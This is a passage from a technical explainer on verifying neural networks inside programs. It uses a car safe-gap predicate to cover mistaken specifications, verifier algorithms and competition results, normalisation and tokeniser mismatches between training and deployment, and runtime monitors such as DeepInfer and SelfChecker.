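Suppose training produced the safe_gap network with 2.6 in place of 2.5, so that it accepts an unsafe gap of 39 m at 20 m/s. The program correctly divides d by 200, but the specification mistakenly uses 250. The requirement d ≥ 2v then becomes 250·x1 ≥ 80·x2, or x1 ≥ 0.32·x2. The network returns true only when x1 is at least x2/2.6, or about 0.385·x2, which is more than 0.32·x2, so the verifier reports that the requirement holds.

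The proof is correct, but the predicate it covers divides by 250 and therefore accepts only gaps of at least 2.4v, while the program runs a different predicate. With the right constant, the requirement is x1 ≥ 0.4·x2, and the verifier would find a counterexample such as x1 = 0.195 and x2 = 0.5, which is the gap of 39 m at 20 m/s. Lemma 2 holds only for the e that appears in it, so reviewers of the proof must compare that e with the code that runs.

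### The same translation for aircraft

Albarghouthi's example, the limit of 1500 on the score for doing nothing, comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The source code of CAISAR, a platform that translates one specification for many different verifiers, includes the constants for normalising each quantity. A program subtracts one constant and divides by another:

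| Quantity | Real-world value | Calculation | Network value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 55,947 feet | (55,947 − 19,791) / 60,261 | about 0.6 |
| Own speed | 1145 feet per second | (1145 − 650) / 1100 | 0.45 |
| Score for doing nothing | 1500 | (1500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 | about 3.991 |

Unlike the car's network, these networks also have normalised outputs. If a specification normalises the inputs but leaves the output limit at 1500, the verifier checks that the network's raw output is at most 1500. In real units that is 1500 × 373.94992 + 7.51888, or about 561,000. A proof would almost certainly succeed, but it would be useless because this limit is far looser than the intended one.

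CAISAR's specification avoids this by putting both conversions inside a small function with a contract. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
runP1(i)
  requires  i is valid, and the other aircraft is distant and slow
  ensures   result <= 1500
  j = normalize_input(i)
  return denormalize_output(network(j)[clear_of_conflict])
```

The precondition and the guarantee are both in real-world units, and a reader can check them against the engineers' original requirement.

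### Vehicle and CAISAR

Daggitt and colleagues' claim that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap seems a little harsh, since this contract includes the normalisation and covers roughly what Lemma 2 covers. CAISAR does lack the link to a proof about the surrounding program. Vehicle can export a verified requirement to Agda, where it becomes a step in the proof that the car stays on the road. The network is too large for Agda, so Agda relies on Vehicle's result for that step without checking it.

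Vehicle also uses the specification in training, because networks often fail to learn such requirements from examples alone. It converts the requirement into a formula that measures how badly the network violates it, and the training program reduces this violation along with the ordinary error. The trained network may still violate the requirement, so the developer still has to run the verifier afterwards.

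CAISAR's advantage is that it can pass one specification to all the leading verifiers and combine several on one problem, whereas Vehicle sends its queries only to Marabou. However, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that CAISAR's language cannot include an array's size in its type. Vehicle's language can, so Vehicle rejects a specification that refers to the sixth score of a network that outputs only five.

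A requirement written in either language can be proved only if a verifier supports it. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, in which variables are only multiplied by constants and added together. The two-second rule is linear, but a rule based on braking distance is not, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Vehicle rejects such a rule and explains why. It also rejects requirements that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every speed there is a distance at which the predicate returns true".

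The way an author writes a requirement can also make it unaffordable. Vehicle's *Tips and tricks*, a page of an older manual, describes an image classifier that should give none of its ten classes a score above 0.2 when the image is unlike anything it was trained on. An author could compute the largest score with ten "if" statements and compare it with 0.2. Each "if" doubles the number of cases, so Vehicle would generate 2¹⁰ = 1024 queries. Stating directly that every score is at most 0.2 avoids this. (As printed, the manual's improved version compares the pixels of the image with 0.2 instead of the scores, which shows how easily an error gets into a specification.)

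VNN-LIB, the standard format for queries to verifiers, sits below both languages. Its first version could refer to only one network per query and had no precise definition, so tools read the same file slightly differently. Some authors had to build part of the requirement into the network as extra layers because the format couldn't express it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format an exact grammar, types and meaning, and allows several networks and nonlinear conditions.

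### How a verifier settles a query

Verifiers usually begin by searching for a counterexample, since a single one settles the query. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists by calculating bounds on each layer in turn.

Suppose a network with two neurons computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the distance of x from 0. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. This bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which is impossible.

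One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the inputs into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the proof succeeds.

The other remedy is to use a better bound for each term, a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so this proves the requirement without splitting.

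Large networks need both tight bounds and case splitting. Every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may require a split, and thirty such neurons have over a billion combinations of cases. Tight bounds show in advance which case applies to many neurons, so those neurons need no split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results from the annual competition for network verifiers that show the value of splitting. A deliberately simple tool that only searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three tools that also split cases settled all 186, each within about two minutes. They proved the requirement for 139 queries and found a counterexample for the other 47.

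### Why some queries are out of reach

The number of cases can grow very quickly whatever the verifier does, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, by running the network, but finding one is as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. To prove that it is this hard, it is enough to turn a problem already known to be that hard into a query about a network.

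The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test this clause: max(0, c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. If the network subtracts the values of all such neurons from 1, the result is 1 exactly when every clause holds. A few more neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that answered every query quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

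This describes the worst case. The competition includes 100 networks built in this way from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100 cases.

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, the constants set during training. It also appeared in the 2025 contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about this network. Across the main track, it settled 3164 of 3373 queries, or 94%. The runner-up, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months, settled 3108.

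However, size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. On two small vision transformers, image networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 queries, because transformers contain more complicated functions than max(0, x). Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. Those results may be correct, but the benchmark excluded cases with known counterexamples, so it would not expose a tool that wrongly declares requirements true. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

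The type of query matters just as much. The queries about the largest network concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, whereas a requirement like the one on safe_gap must hold for every permitted distance and speed. The competition includes 12 queries of this second kind, about safety conditions that must hold in every state of a controlled system. Three tools settled all 12, but the networks in those queries have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

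### From the answer back to the inputs

A verifier checks a set of inputs chosen in advance. If the check fails, the programmer may still want to know for which inputs the predicate can be relied on. Finding them means working backwards from an answer to the set of inputs that produce it, which is called the preimage of the answer.

Computing the preimage exactly is even harder than verification. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem like 3-SAT instead of finding one. Researchers therefore approximate it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) does so with the same linear bounds that verifiers use. Suppose the predicate returns true when the network's score is at least 0, and the bounds show that

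A·x + b ≤ score(x) ≤ C·x + d

for every input x in some box. Wherever A·x + b is at least 0, the score must be too, so the predicate certainly returns true. These inputs form an under-approximation, which lies entirely inside the preimage. The inputs for which C·x + d is at least 0 form an over-approximation, which contains the whole preimage and possibly more. Dividing the box into smaller ones tightens both.

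A region used in a program should be simple enough to check at every call. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes a search for a set of separate regions, such as boxes, that lie inside the preimage and cover at least a chosen share of it. For safe_gap with the correct 2.5, one box contains distances from 80 to 200 m and speeds up to 40 m/s. The score is lowest at 80 m and 40 m/s, where it is 2.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 0, so the predicate returns true everywhere in the box. This box covers 75% of the inputs for which the predicate returns true. Adding a box for distances from 40 to 80 m and speeds up to 20 m/s raises the coverage to 87.5%, and two smaller boxes raise it to 93.75%.

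The boxes can serve as a precondition for the guarantee that safe_gap returns true. This precondition is sound because the boxes contain only inputs for which the predicate returns true, though they may leave some out. For example, the predicate also returns true at 50 m and 22 m/s, but this point lies outside the first two boxes, so a caller that relies on them has no guarantee there. An over-approximation would be unsound as a precondition because it may contain inputs for which the predicate returns false. It can instead be used to show that the predicate never accepts an unsafe gap, by checking that every input in it satisfies d ≥ 2v.

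*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* also covers regions that meet the conditions only with a stated probability. A caller that needs certainty cannot use these regions as a precondition.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

This conversion works only if someone can state the requirement in real-world units. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to images and language, where such requirements are hard to state.

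For images, one workaround is to replace the camera with another network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator draws an image of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The requirement is then simply that the estimate must be close to the given distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and a counterexample may be due to an error in the generator.

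For language, another benchmark in the competition uses a small classifier that detects, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of 1080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 contained a point that the classifier got wrong. Neither result can be easily restated as a claim about sentences, because a failing point may not correspond to any sentence and a new rewording may fall outside a box that passed. The embedding gap remains open here because the function e is itself a large network, which nobody can solve for the sentence the way Vehicle solves (x + 4)/8 for x.

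## What happens when inputs are normalised differently from the training data?

The guarantees for safe_gap hold only if the running program divides distances by 200 and speeds by 40, as the training code did.

### Where the constants come from

The two most common formulas both use constants calculated from the training data. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

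In safe_gap the minimum is 0 for both inputs, so the program only has to divide. Standardisation subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

If the training speeds had a mean of 20 m/s and a standard deviation of 8 m/s, standardisation would turn a speed of 20 m/s into 0 and 36 m/s into 2. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), a study of models that control robots, lists quantile normalisation as another option. It works like min-max scaling but uses, for example, the 1st and 99th percentiles as its limits. Under min-max scaling, a single faulty distance reading of 2,000 m would squeeze all the real distances into the bottom tenth of the range.

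These normalisation constants are usually stored separately from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training robot models, calculates them over the whole dataset and saves them next to the data in a file called stats.json. Anyone who copies the weights without that file has to get the constants from somewhere else.

The code that applies the constants can get lost too. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens when a company puts a trained model into a phone app. The app developer has to write new code that does exactly what the training code did, and has no easy way to check it. Some of the original steps happen inside the training framework, so even the model's author may not know about them. The resulting difference between values in training and in operation is called training–serving skew.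 *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes it as the central correctness concern of research on systems that supply models with data.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are, but there is some evidence. Developers interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) named inconsistent preprocessing among the most common sources of failure. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, note that developers omit a preprocessing step more often than they get one wrong. *torchtest2* (2026), which evaluates a tool for testing models, examined 27 bugs that produced no error message and concluded that such a tool could not catch 21 of them, mostly bugs in the code around the model. Most of these were bugs in training, so the figure is weak evidence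 of how often deployed programs go wrong.

### Four errors in safe_gap

At 20 m/s the correct predicate accepts only gaps of 40 m or more. Suppose a programmer copies the constants from a project about faster cars and divides the speed by 60. The predicate then returns true when 2.5 · (d/200) ≥ v/60, which simplifies to d ≥ 1.33v, so it accepts a gap of 27 m at 20 m/s.

If the programmer forgets to normalise the inputs, the condition becomes 2.5d ≥ v, or d ≥ 0.4v. The predicate then accepts a gap of 8 m at 20 m/s, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds.

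The opposite mistake is to normalise twice, for instance because the sensor software has already normalised the inputs. The network then receives d/40,000 and v/1,600, and the condition becomes d ≥ 10v. At 20 m/s the predicate returns true only if the distance is at least 200 m, and at any higher speed it never returns true within the permitted distances.

The last error is to clip the speed, replacing anything above 40 m/s with 40, to keep the network's inputs in range. A car travelling at 45 m/s with a gap of 85 m then gets a score of 2.5 × 0.425 − 1 = 0.0625, so the predicate returns true, although the car needs 90 m. Without clipping, the speed input would be 1.125 and the score −0.0625, so this one-neuron network would correctly return false.

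None of the four raises an error, because the network always receives two ordinary numbers. The table compares them, with the share of correct answers calculated for distances and speeds spread evenly over their permitted ranges.

| Error | Returns true when | Shortest accepted gap at 20 m/s | Correct answers | Network inputs between 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | d ≥ 2v | 40 m | 100% | Yes |
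| Speed divided by 60 | d ≥ 1.33v | 27 m | 93% | Yes |
| Normalisation skipped | d ≥ 0.4v | 8 m | 84% | No |
| Normalised twice | d ≥ 10v | 200 m | 45% | Yes |
| Speed clipped at 40 | d ≥ 2v, but d ≥ 80 above 40 m/s | 40 m | 100% | Yes |

Normalising twice makes the predicate return "false" for a car travelling at 20 m/s with 150 m of free road ahead. This makes it the dangerous error for a caller that makes an emergency stop on "false". If the caller instead accelerates on "true", normalising twice is the only one of the four errors that leads to more cautious driving, and the other three can cause a crash.

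Accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous a normalisation error is. If the program skips normalisation, the predicate is right for 84% of inputs but accepts four-fifths of the unsafe gaps. Normalising twice makes it wrong for more than half of inputs, but it then accepts no unsafe gaps. Clipping doesn't change accuracy on a test set limited to the permitted speeds, because none of them is above 40.

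A range check on the network's inputs catches only skipped normalisation, where a distance of 50 m arrives as 50, and it misses even that when d and v are both at most 1. Dividing by 60 produces speeds between 0 and 0.67, and normalising twice produces tiny values, so both errors pass the check. Clipping moves an out-of-range value into the range before the check runs. Checking the raw speed before clipping it would detect the 45 m/s.

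### Images and speech

The first systematic measurements of such errors on phones date from 2021. Qiu and colleagues built a tool that records the intermediate values inside an app, from the raw input through every layer of the network. It then runs the same inputs through a reference pipeline, a trusted copy of the whole computation. In their experiments, they adapted this pipeline from the original training code. If accuracy is lower in the app, the tool compares the two records layer by layer. A difference at the first layer suggests a mistake in preparing the input. Developers can also add short tests for particular mistakes, such as checking whether the two inputs match after swapping the red and blue channels in one of them.

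Image models differ in what they need. One popular network takes colours in the order red, green, blue, on a scale from −1 to 1. Another takes blue first, and a third uses a scale from 0 to 1. The team introduced one mistake at a time into apps that classify photographs:

| Mistake | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different method of resizing the image | 1–3% |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19% |
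| Scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The wrong scale reduces accuracy because it lowers the image's contrast. On the network's scale from −1 to 1, black is −1, mid-grey is 0 and white is 1. If the app uses a scale from 0 to 1, black becomes 0, which is the network's value for mid-grey. White is still 1, so the image has half its contrast. The network still recognises many objects, so a developer who tries the app on a few photographs may conclude that it works. A check that all values lie between −1 and 1 would also miss the error.

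Rotation lowered accuracy the most, even though the training data for most of the networks included rotated or flipped images. The effects on other tasks were smaller. In object detection, swapped channels and the wrong scale lowered the standard score by up to 4%, and a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%. For speech, the app first turns the sound into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. Normalising the spectrogram the wrong way significantly reduced the accuracy of both speech models tested.

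These networks are old, but the mechanism does not depend on their age. *SysNoise* (2023) found that differences in the software that decodes and resizes images also degrade detection and segmentation models, and that the usual robustness methods, such as training on deliberately varied images, help only a little. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different phones, partly because the phones compress and process pictures differently. App developers control little of that processing.

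### The right network with the wrong file

In the simplest recent examples, the program loads the correct weights but applies the wrong normalisation constants or none. The *common pitfalls* page in the manual of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, trains a small model on standardised data and then gives it raw test data. The mean squared error is 62.80, compared with 0.90 when the program standardises the test data too. The library reports no problem in either case.

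An error that large would make most people suspicious, but a smaller one could easily be mistaken for the network's true accuracy. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026) describes an astronomy project, run by a team of AI agents under human supervision, in which this nearly happened. The project's network predicts a star's spectrum from nine numbers, including the star's temperature and the amounts of five elements. In one evaluation the mean error was about 0.024, on a scale where 1 is the star's brightness without any absorption. Two of the agents compared the evaluation with the training set-up and found that the two used different scaler files, which hold the normalisation constants. With the files from training, the error fell to 0.003681, less than a sixth of the first figure.

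The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the mismatched files also stored their numbers at a higher precision than the matching ones. Gebran and Bentley say they cannot tell how much each difference contributed. The lower precision still keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone seems an unlikely cause. The account also comes from a summary that one of the agents wrote afterwards, without the original logs. Even so, it shows how a mismatch can make a good network look mediocre, and without the comparison the researchers might have spent weeks trying to improve a network that already worked well.

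A program can make the same mistake on the way out of the network. Many robot models return each movement as a normalised value z, and the program converts it into a physical command with

command = q01 + z · (q99 − q01),

where q01 and q99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the training data. If these are −0.5 and 0.5, then z = 0.5 means "do not move". With constants of −0.3 and 0.7 from another dataset, the same output becomes a movement of 0.2.

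In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) tested the effect with 30 recorded demonstrations of a simulated robot arm. Tai normalised the movements with the correct constants, converted them back and replayed them, and the arm completed the task in 28 cases. When Tai converted the same normalised movements back with constants from a closely related dataset, which someone could plausibly copy by mistake, only 2 of the 28 still succeeded. On three other sets of tasks, successes fell from 26 to between 0 and 4, from 28 to 0, and from 23 to 0 or 1, depending on the file. Constants a quarter of the way from the correct values to the wrong ones were enough to reduce the 28 successes to 17.

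An engineer can calculate the change in every command before the robot moves, since it depends only on z and the two sets of constants. But the size of the change only roughly predicts how many successes will be lost. In the first set of tasks, a file that shifted the commands by 0.152 on average left 8 successes, while one that shifted them by 0.132 left 5. The replays also used fixed commands, so the robot could not use its camera to detect and correct errors. A robot under the network's live control might do better or worse.

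Retraining can cause the same mismatch without anybody copying a file. *FAN* (2026) studies robots that keep learning new tasks. If the developer recalculates the constants after adding new data, every normalised value changes its physical meaning, including the values that the network learned earlier. In safe_gap, an input of 0.5 means 20 m/s when the highest training speed is 40 m/s. If the developer adds data from a faster car and recalculates with a maximum of 60 m/s, the same input means 30 m/s.

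### Tokenisers and prompt templates

For a language model, the tokeniser is the counterpart of normalisation. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model learns what each number stands for during training, so it needs the same tokeniser when it is used.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a patient's message in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and judges how urgent the case is. When the tokeniser files were missing from the model's directory, the software loaded without reporting a problem and created a vocabulary of five tokens. Every word became the token for "unknown", so the classifier gave every message the same answer, based on how common each level of urgency was in training. The probabilities still added up to 1, and the same message always got the same result. Bayizere first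 took this for a flaw in the trained model and discovered the cause only because the results contradicted an earlier record.

A similar failure spoiled part of an experiment in *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how many tokens different tokenisers need for African languages. One tokeniser had only partly downloaded. It loaded without an error and returned zero tokens for every text in all 22 languages, and the program accepted the zeros as data. Some tokeniser faults are easier to spot. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a debugging exercise in which a library upgrade changes three tokeniser settings, and a model asked for the capital of France then replies "France France France".

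Smaller differences in the text have less predictable effects. Qiu and colleagues found that converting film reviews to lower case drastically changed a model's internal values but did not change its accuracy at judging the reviews. In Bayizere's classifier, putting the message in capitals changed the predicted urgency for 31.5% of inputs. This may be because the training data contained no messages in capitals, but Bayizere points out that the classifier was already unsure of most answers. The test used variants of only nine sentences, so the percentage is very rough.

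Chat models also need a prompt template, which adds the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of each speaker's turn in their training data. A model doesn't always do best with the template from its training. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on a set of eight tasks, and the average score was 0.21 with the model's own template and 0.31 with a plainer one designed for another model. The largest losses came on tasks that require a strictly formatted answer, so the chat template may have led to conversational replies that the scoring did not accept. On a second set of tasks, the two templates were level. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), all six models answered fewer mathematics questions correctly with their own template than without any.

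A programmer therefore can't choose a template by looking up which one was used in training. The accuracy measured with the best-performing template applies only to that template, so a caller that relies on the figure must use the same one.

When a model's output goes to another program, small faults in the template that formats the model's input can matter a great deal. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and match the near-perfect tool calls (structured requests that ordinary code carries out) of Moonshot's own service. It advises using only copies of the model with a corrected template. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the next version replaces the text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM has written its own versions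 of this program in two languages, so several implementations still have to produce the same tokens.

### Which remedy catches which error

The four errors in safe_gap provide a simple test for the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Speed divided by 60 | Normalisation skipped | Normalised twice | Speed clipped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation inside the model file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Types that carry units | No | Yes | Yes | No |
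| Constants versioned with the weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Known pairs replayed at start-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a pair above 40 m/s |
| Comparison with a reference pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with test data above 40 m/s |

Putting the normalisation inside the model file removes a source of error, because callers no longer need to do it themselves. For safe_gap, the developer can multiply the constants into the network, since 2.5 · (d/200) − v/40 equals 0.0125d − 0.025v. The new network then takes metres and metres per second directly. Some image models already include their preprocessing, as Qiu and colleagues mention, and scikit-learn recommends a "pipeline" object that stores the scaling and the model together. However, if an old caller still divides by 200 and 40 after the change, the inputs are normalised twice and the predicate requires d ≥ 10v. Clipping in the caller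 also goes undetected, because a real speed of 45 m/s reaches the model as 40 m/s, which is a valid input.

Types can prevent exactly this double normalisation. The programmer defines separate types for metres, metres per second and normalised inputs:

```
normalise : (Metres, MetresPerSecond) -> NetworkInput
network   : NetworkInput -> Score
```

The compiler then rejects a program that passes metres straight to the network or normalises a value twice. It would also reject a distance in feet, which none of the other remedies would detect if the mistake happens before the call. But it can't detect a wrong scaling constant, because dividing by 60 produces a NetworkInput just as dividing by 40 does, or a clipped speed, because clipping doesn't change the type. The protection also ends wherever the program converts its values into plain arrays of numbers, as most machine-learning libraries require.

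To catch a wrong constant, Tai recommends treating the constants as part of the model. The developer gives them a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, and the program checks both before it runs. Similarly, Bayizere's service reads settings such as the maximum input length and the decision thresholds from the model's directory, and won't start if it can't apply them exactly. These checks ensure that the program has the right file, but it could still apply the constants twice or not at all. A matching hash also doesn't show that a file is complete. In Bayizere's project, an incomplete archive once passed a checksum test because the checksum had been computed from that same archive.

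Replaying known examples tests how the program uses the constants. The developer records a few inputs and outputs from the training code, and the program recomputes the outputs at start-up. *Adaptive Orchestration for Large-Scale Inference on Heterogeneous Accelerator Systems* (2025) describes such a check before each release. The choice of examples matters a lot if the program compares only true and false. A gap of 50 m at 20 m/s should give "true", and still does if the program divides speed by 60 or skips normalisation. A gap of 30 m at the same speed exposes both errors but not double normalisation.

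Comparing scores is much more sensitive. For 50 m and 20 m/s, the correct score is 0.125. Dividing by 60 gives about 0.292, skipping normalisation gives 105, and normalising twice gives about −0.009, so this one example catches all three errors. Detecting clipping requires an example above 40 m/s, which a developer may leave out because such speeds are not permitted. For a language model, the check should test the tokeniser directly. Bayizere tests the classifier with a script, separate from the service, that now measures vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens and reports a failure if either is wrong. Bayizere also considered running each message twice, with and without changes to its capitals and punctuation, and comparing the answers. That would reveal an unstable classifier but not a missing tokeniser, since both versions would consist of unknown tokens and get the same answer.

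A reference pipeline lets the developer extend the comparison to any number of inputs and see where the two computations differ. For safe_gap, it would show a normalised speed of 0.333 where the training code has 0.5. Qiu and colleagues needed 4 lines of code to test a preprocessing step with their tool and 25 without it. But they warn that app developers often have no reference pipeline and write one themselves. If a developer wrongly believes that the network takes values from 0 to 1, both pipelines will contain the same mistake and their outputs will match.

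Test data can also share a mistake with the code it tests. *TokTier* (2026) presents a faster tokeniser that must produce exactly the same tokens as an existing reference tokeniser. Parts of it used version 15 of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, while the reference used version 16, and the two differed on about 9,700 characters. Sixty million artificial test texts did not reveal the difference, because the program that generated them also used version 15 and could not produce those characters. Two hours of testing on real web pages revealed it, and the developers now extract every character table directly from the reference tokeniser.

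## Can the program tell that an input is one the network cannot handle?

A program can normalise every input correctly and still pass the network a kind of input that its training data never covered. Developers add runtime monitors to catch such inputs, but a monitor may check any of three things: whether the input lies in the permitted range, whether it comes from the training distribution (the population from which the training data were drawn), or whether the network's answer is right.

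These are easy to confuse. Take the safe_gap network with 2.6 in place of 2.5, and suppose that all its training examples came from dry roads. Suppose also that ice makes the required gap ten times as long, so a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m on a dry road and 400 m on ice. Five calls at that speed give these results:

| Road and gap | Answer | In the permitted range? | From the training distribution? | Right? |
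|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 50 m | true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dry, 39 m | true | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ice, 30 m | false | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ice, 50 m | true | Yes | No | No |
| Dry, 300 m | true | No | No | Yes |

A range check is exact and takes a few comparisons, but the training distribution has no exact boundary to check against. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with photographs brightened in steps. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%, and nobody can say at which step the photographs left the training distribution. Correctness has a clear definition, which is that the network's output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). The set of inputs for which this holds depends on the network and changes when a developer retrains it, whereas the training distribution depends only on the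 data. But the program can't compare f(x) with Ω(x) during operation, because it doesn't have Ω(x), which is why it needs the network.

### Why no check on d and v can detect ice

As with rain, safe_gap has no input that reflects ice. For a 50 m gap at 20 m/s, any check that reads only d and v therefore gives the same result on ice as on a dry road. It either misses the ice or also raises an alarm on the dry road, where the gap is long enough. Inspecting the network's internal values doesn't help, because the network calculates them all from the same two numbers.

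The missing information has to come from another source, such as a thermometer or a wheel-slip sensor. A long series of calls might show signs of ice, since drivers slow down on it, but detecting those signs requires a test on batches of inputs.

A monitor would have a better chance of detecting ice in a version of safe_gap that reads camera images, because ice is often visible.

### Working backwards through the network

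Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, try to derive the precondition from the network itself. Their tool, DeepInfer, uses the weakest precondition, a concept from ordinary program verification that means the least demanding condition on the input that guarantees a given condition on the output. For safe_gap with the correct 2.5 and the output condition "score ≥ 0", the weakest precondition is d ≥ 2v.

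DeepInfer works as follows:

1. Choose a condition on the network's output. In the experiments, the output was a number between 0 and 1 and had to be at least 0.95.
2. Turn it into a condition on the last layer's input, which is also the output of the layer before. Repeat this back to the first layer. The result is a limit on each input feature, such as a patient's age.
3. Count how often the examples in a validation set, which the developer held back from training, break each limit. The average count per feature becomes the threshold.
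4. During operation, count the violations in new data. If more features are above the threshold than below it, report the network's answer as incorrect. If more are below, report it as correct. Some ties give "uncertain".

The second step needs a rule for each kind of layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, so its output is z = Wx + b. The condition z ≥ n then becomes

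x ≥ γ·n − b, where γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

The matrix γ is the least-squares inverse of W. It replaces the ordinary inverse, which exists only if a layer has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information. Ordinary algebra requires subtracting b before multiplying by γ, so the printed rule looks wrong for layers where b isn't zero. If the layer ends with a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that maps any number s to a value between 0 and 1, the rule first inverts the sigmoid. An output of at least 0.95 requires s to be at least ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94.

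### Why the result is not a sound precondition

The correct safe_gap network is a single layer with W = (2.5, −1) and b = 0, so the rule can be applied by hand. The example condition is that the score is at least 0.5, which holds exactly when d ≥ 2v + 40. With two inputs and one output, WᵀW has no inverse, and the pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute, gives γ = (0.345, −0.138). The rule then requires x1 ≥ 0.172 and x2 ≥ −0.069, which means a distance of at least 34.5 m and a speed of at least −2.8 m/s.

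Every permitted speed meets the second limit. A car travelling at 40 m/s with a gap of 40 m therefore satisfies both conditions, although its score is −0.5. Many combinations of distance and speed produce a score of 0.5, and the least-squares inverse picks one of them. The rule turns that point into a separate limit for each feature, so it loses the connection between distance and speed. It also keeps the "at least" sign for speed, although a higher speed lowers the score. The boxes from preimage approximation avoid this problem because a proof covers every point in them.

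The threshold is another difference from a true precondition, which a call either meets or breaks. DeepInfer allows as many violations as the validation data contained on average, so its verdict on an input depends partly on which validation data was used.

Even an exact inversion would not show whether an output is correct, because the condition that DeepInfer starts from concerns only the output's value. A network that estimates the probability of diabetes should return a number near 0 for a healthy patient, but it can return 0.99 by mistake. No calculation on the weights alone can distinguish the mistaken output from a correct one. DeepInfer therefore predicts errors, and only tests can show how accurate its predictions are.

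### The comparison with SelfChecker

Ahmed and colleagues compared DeepInfer with SelfChecker, a tool that Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. SelfChecker relies on the fact that the early layers of an image classifier sometimes indicate the right class even when the last layer gets it wrong. For each layer and class, it uses the training data to estimate the density of the layer's values for examples of that class. For a new image, it infers a class from each layer by choosing the one whose examples are densest around the image's values. It raises an alarm if the classes inferred from most of a selected group of layers differ from the network's final answer. In one example, the network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the classes inferred from its three layers are 1, 6 and 6.

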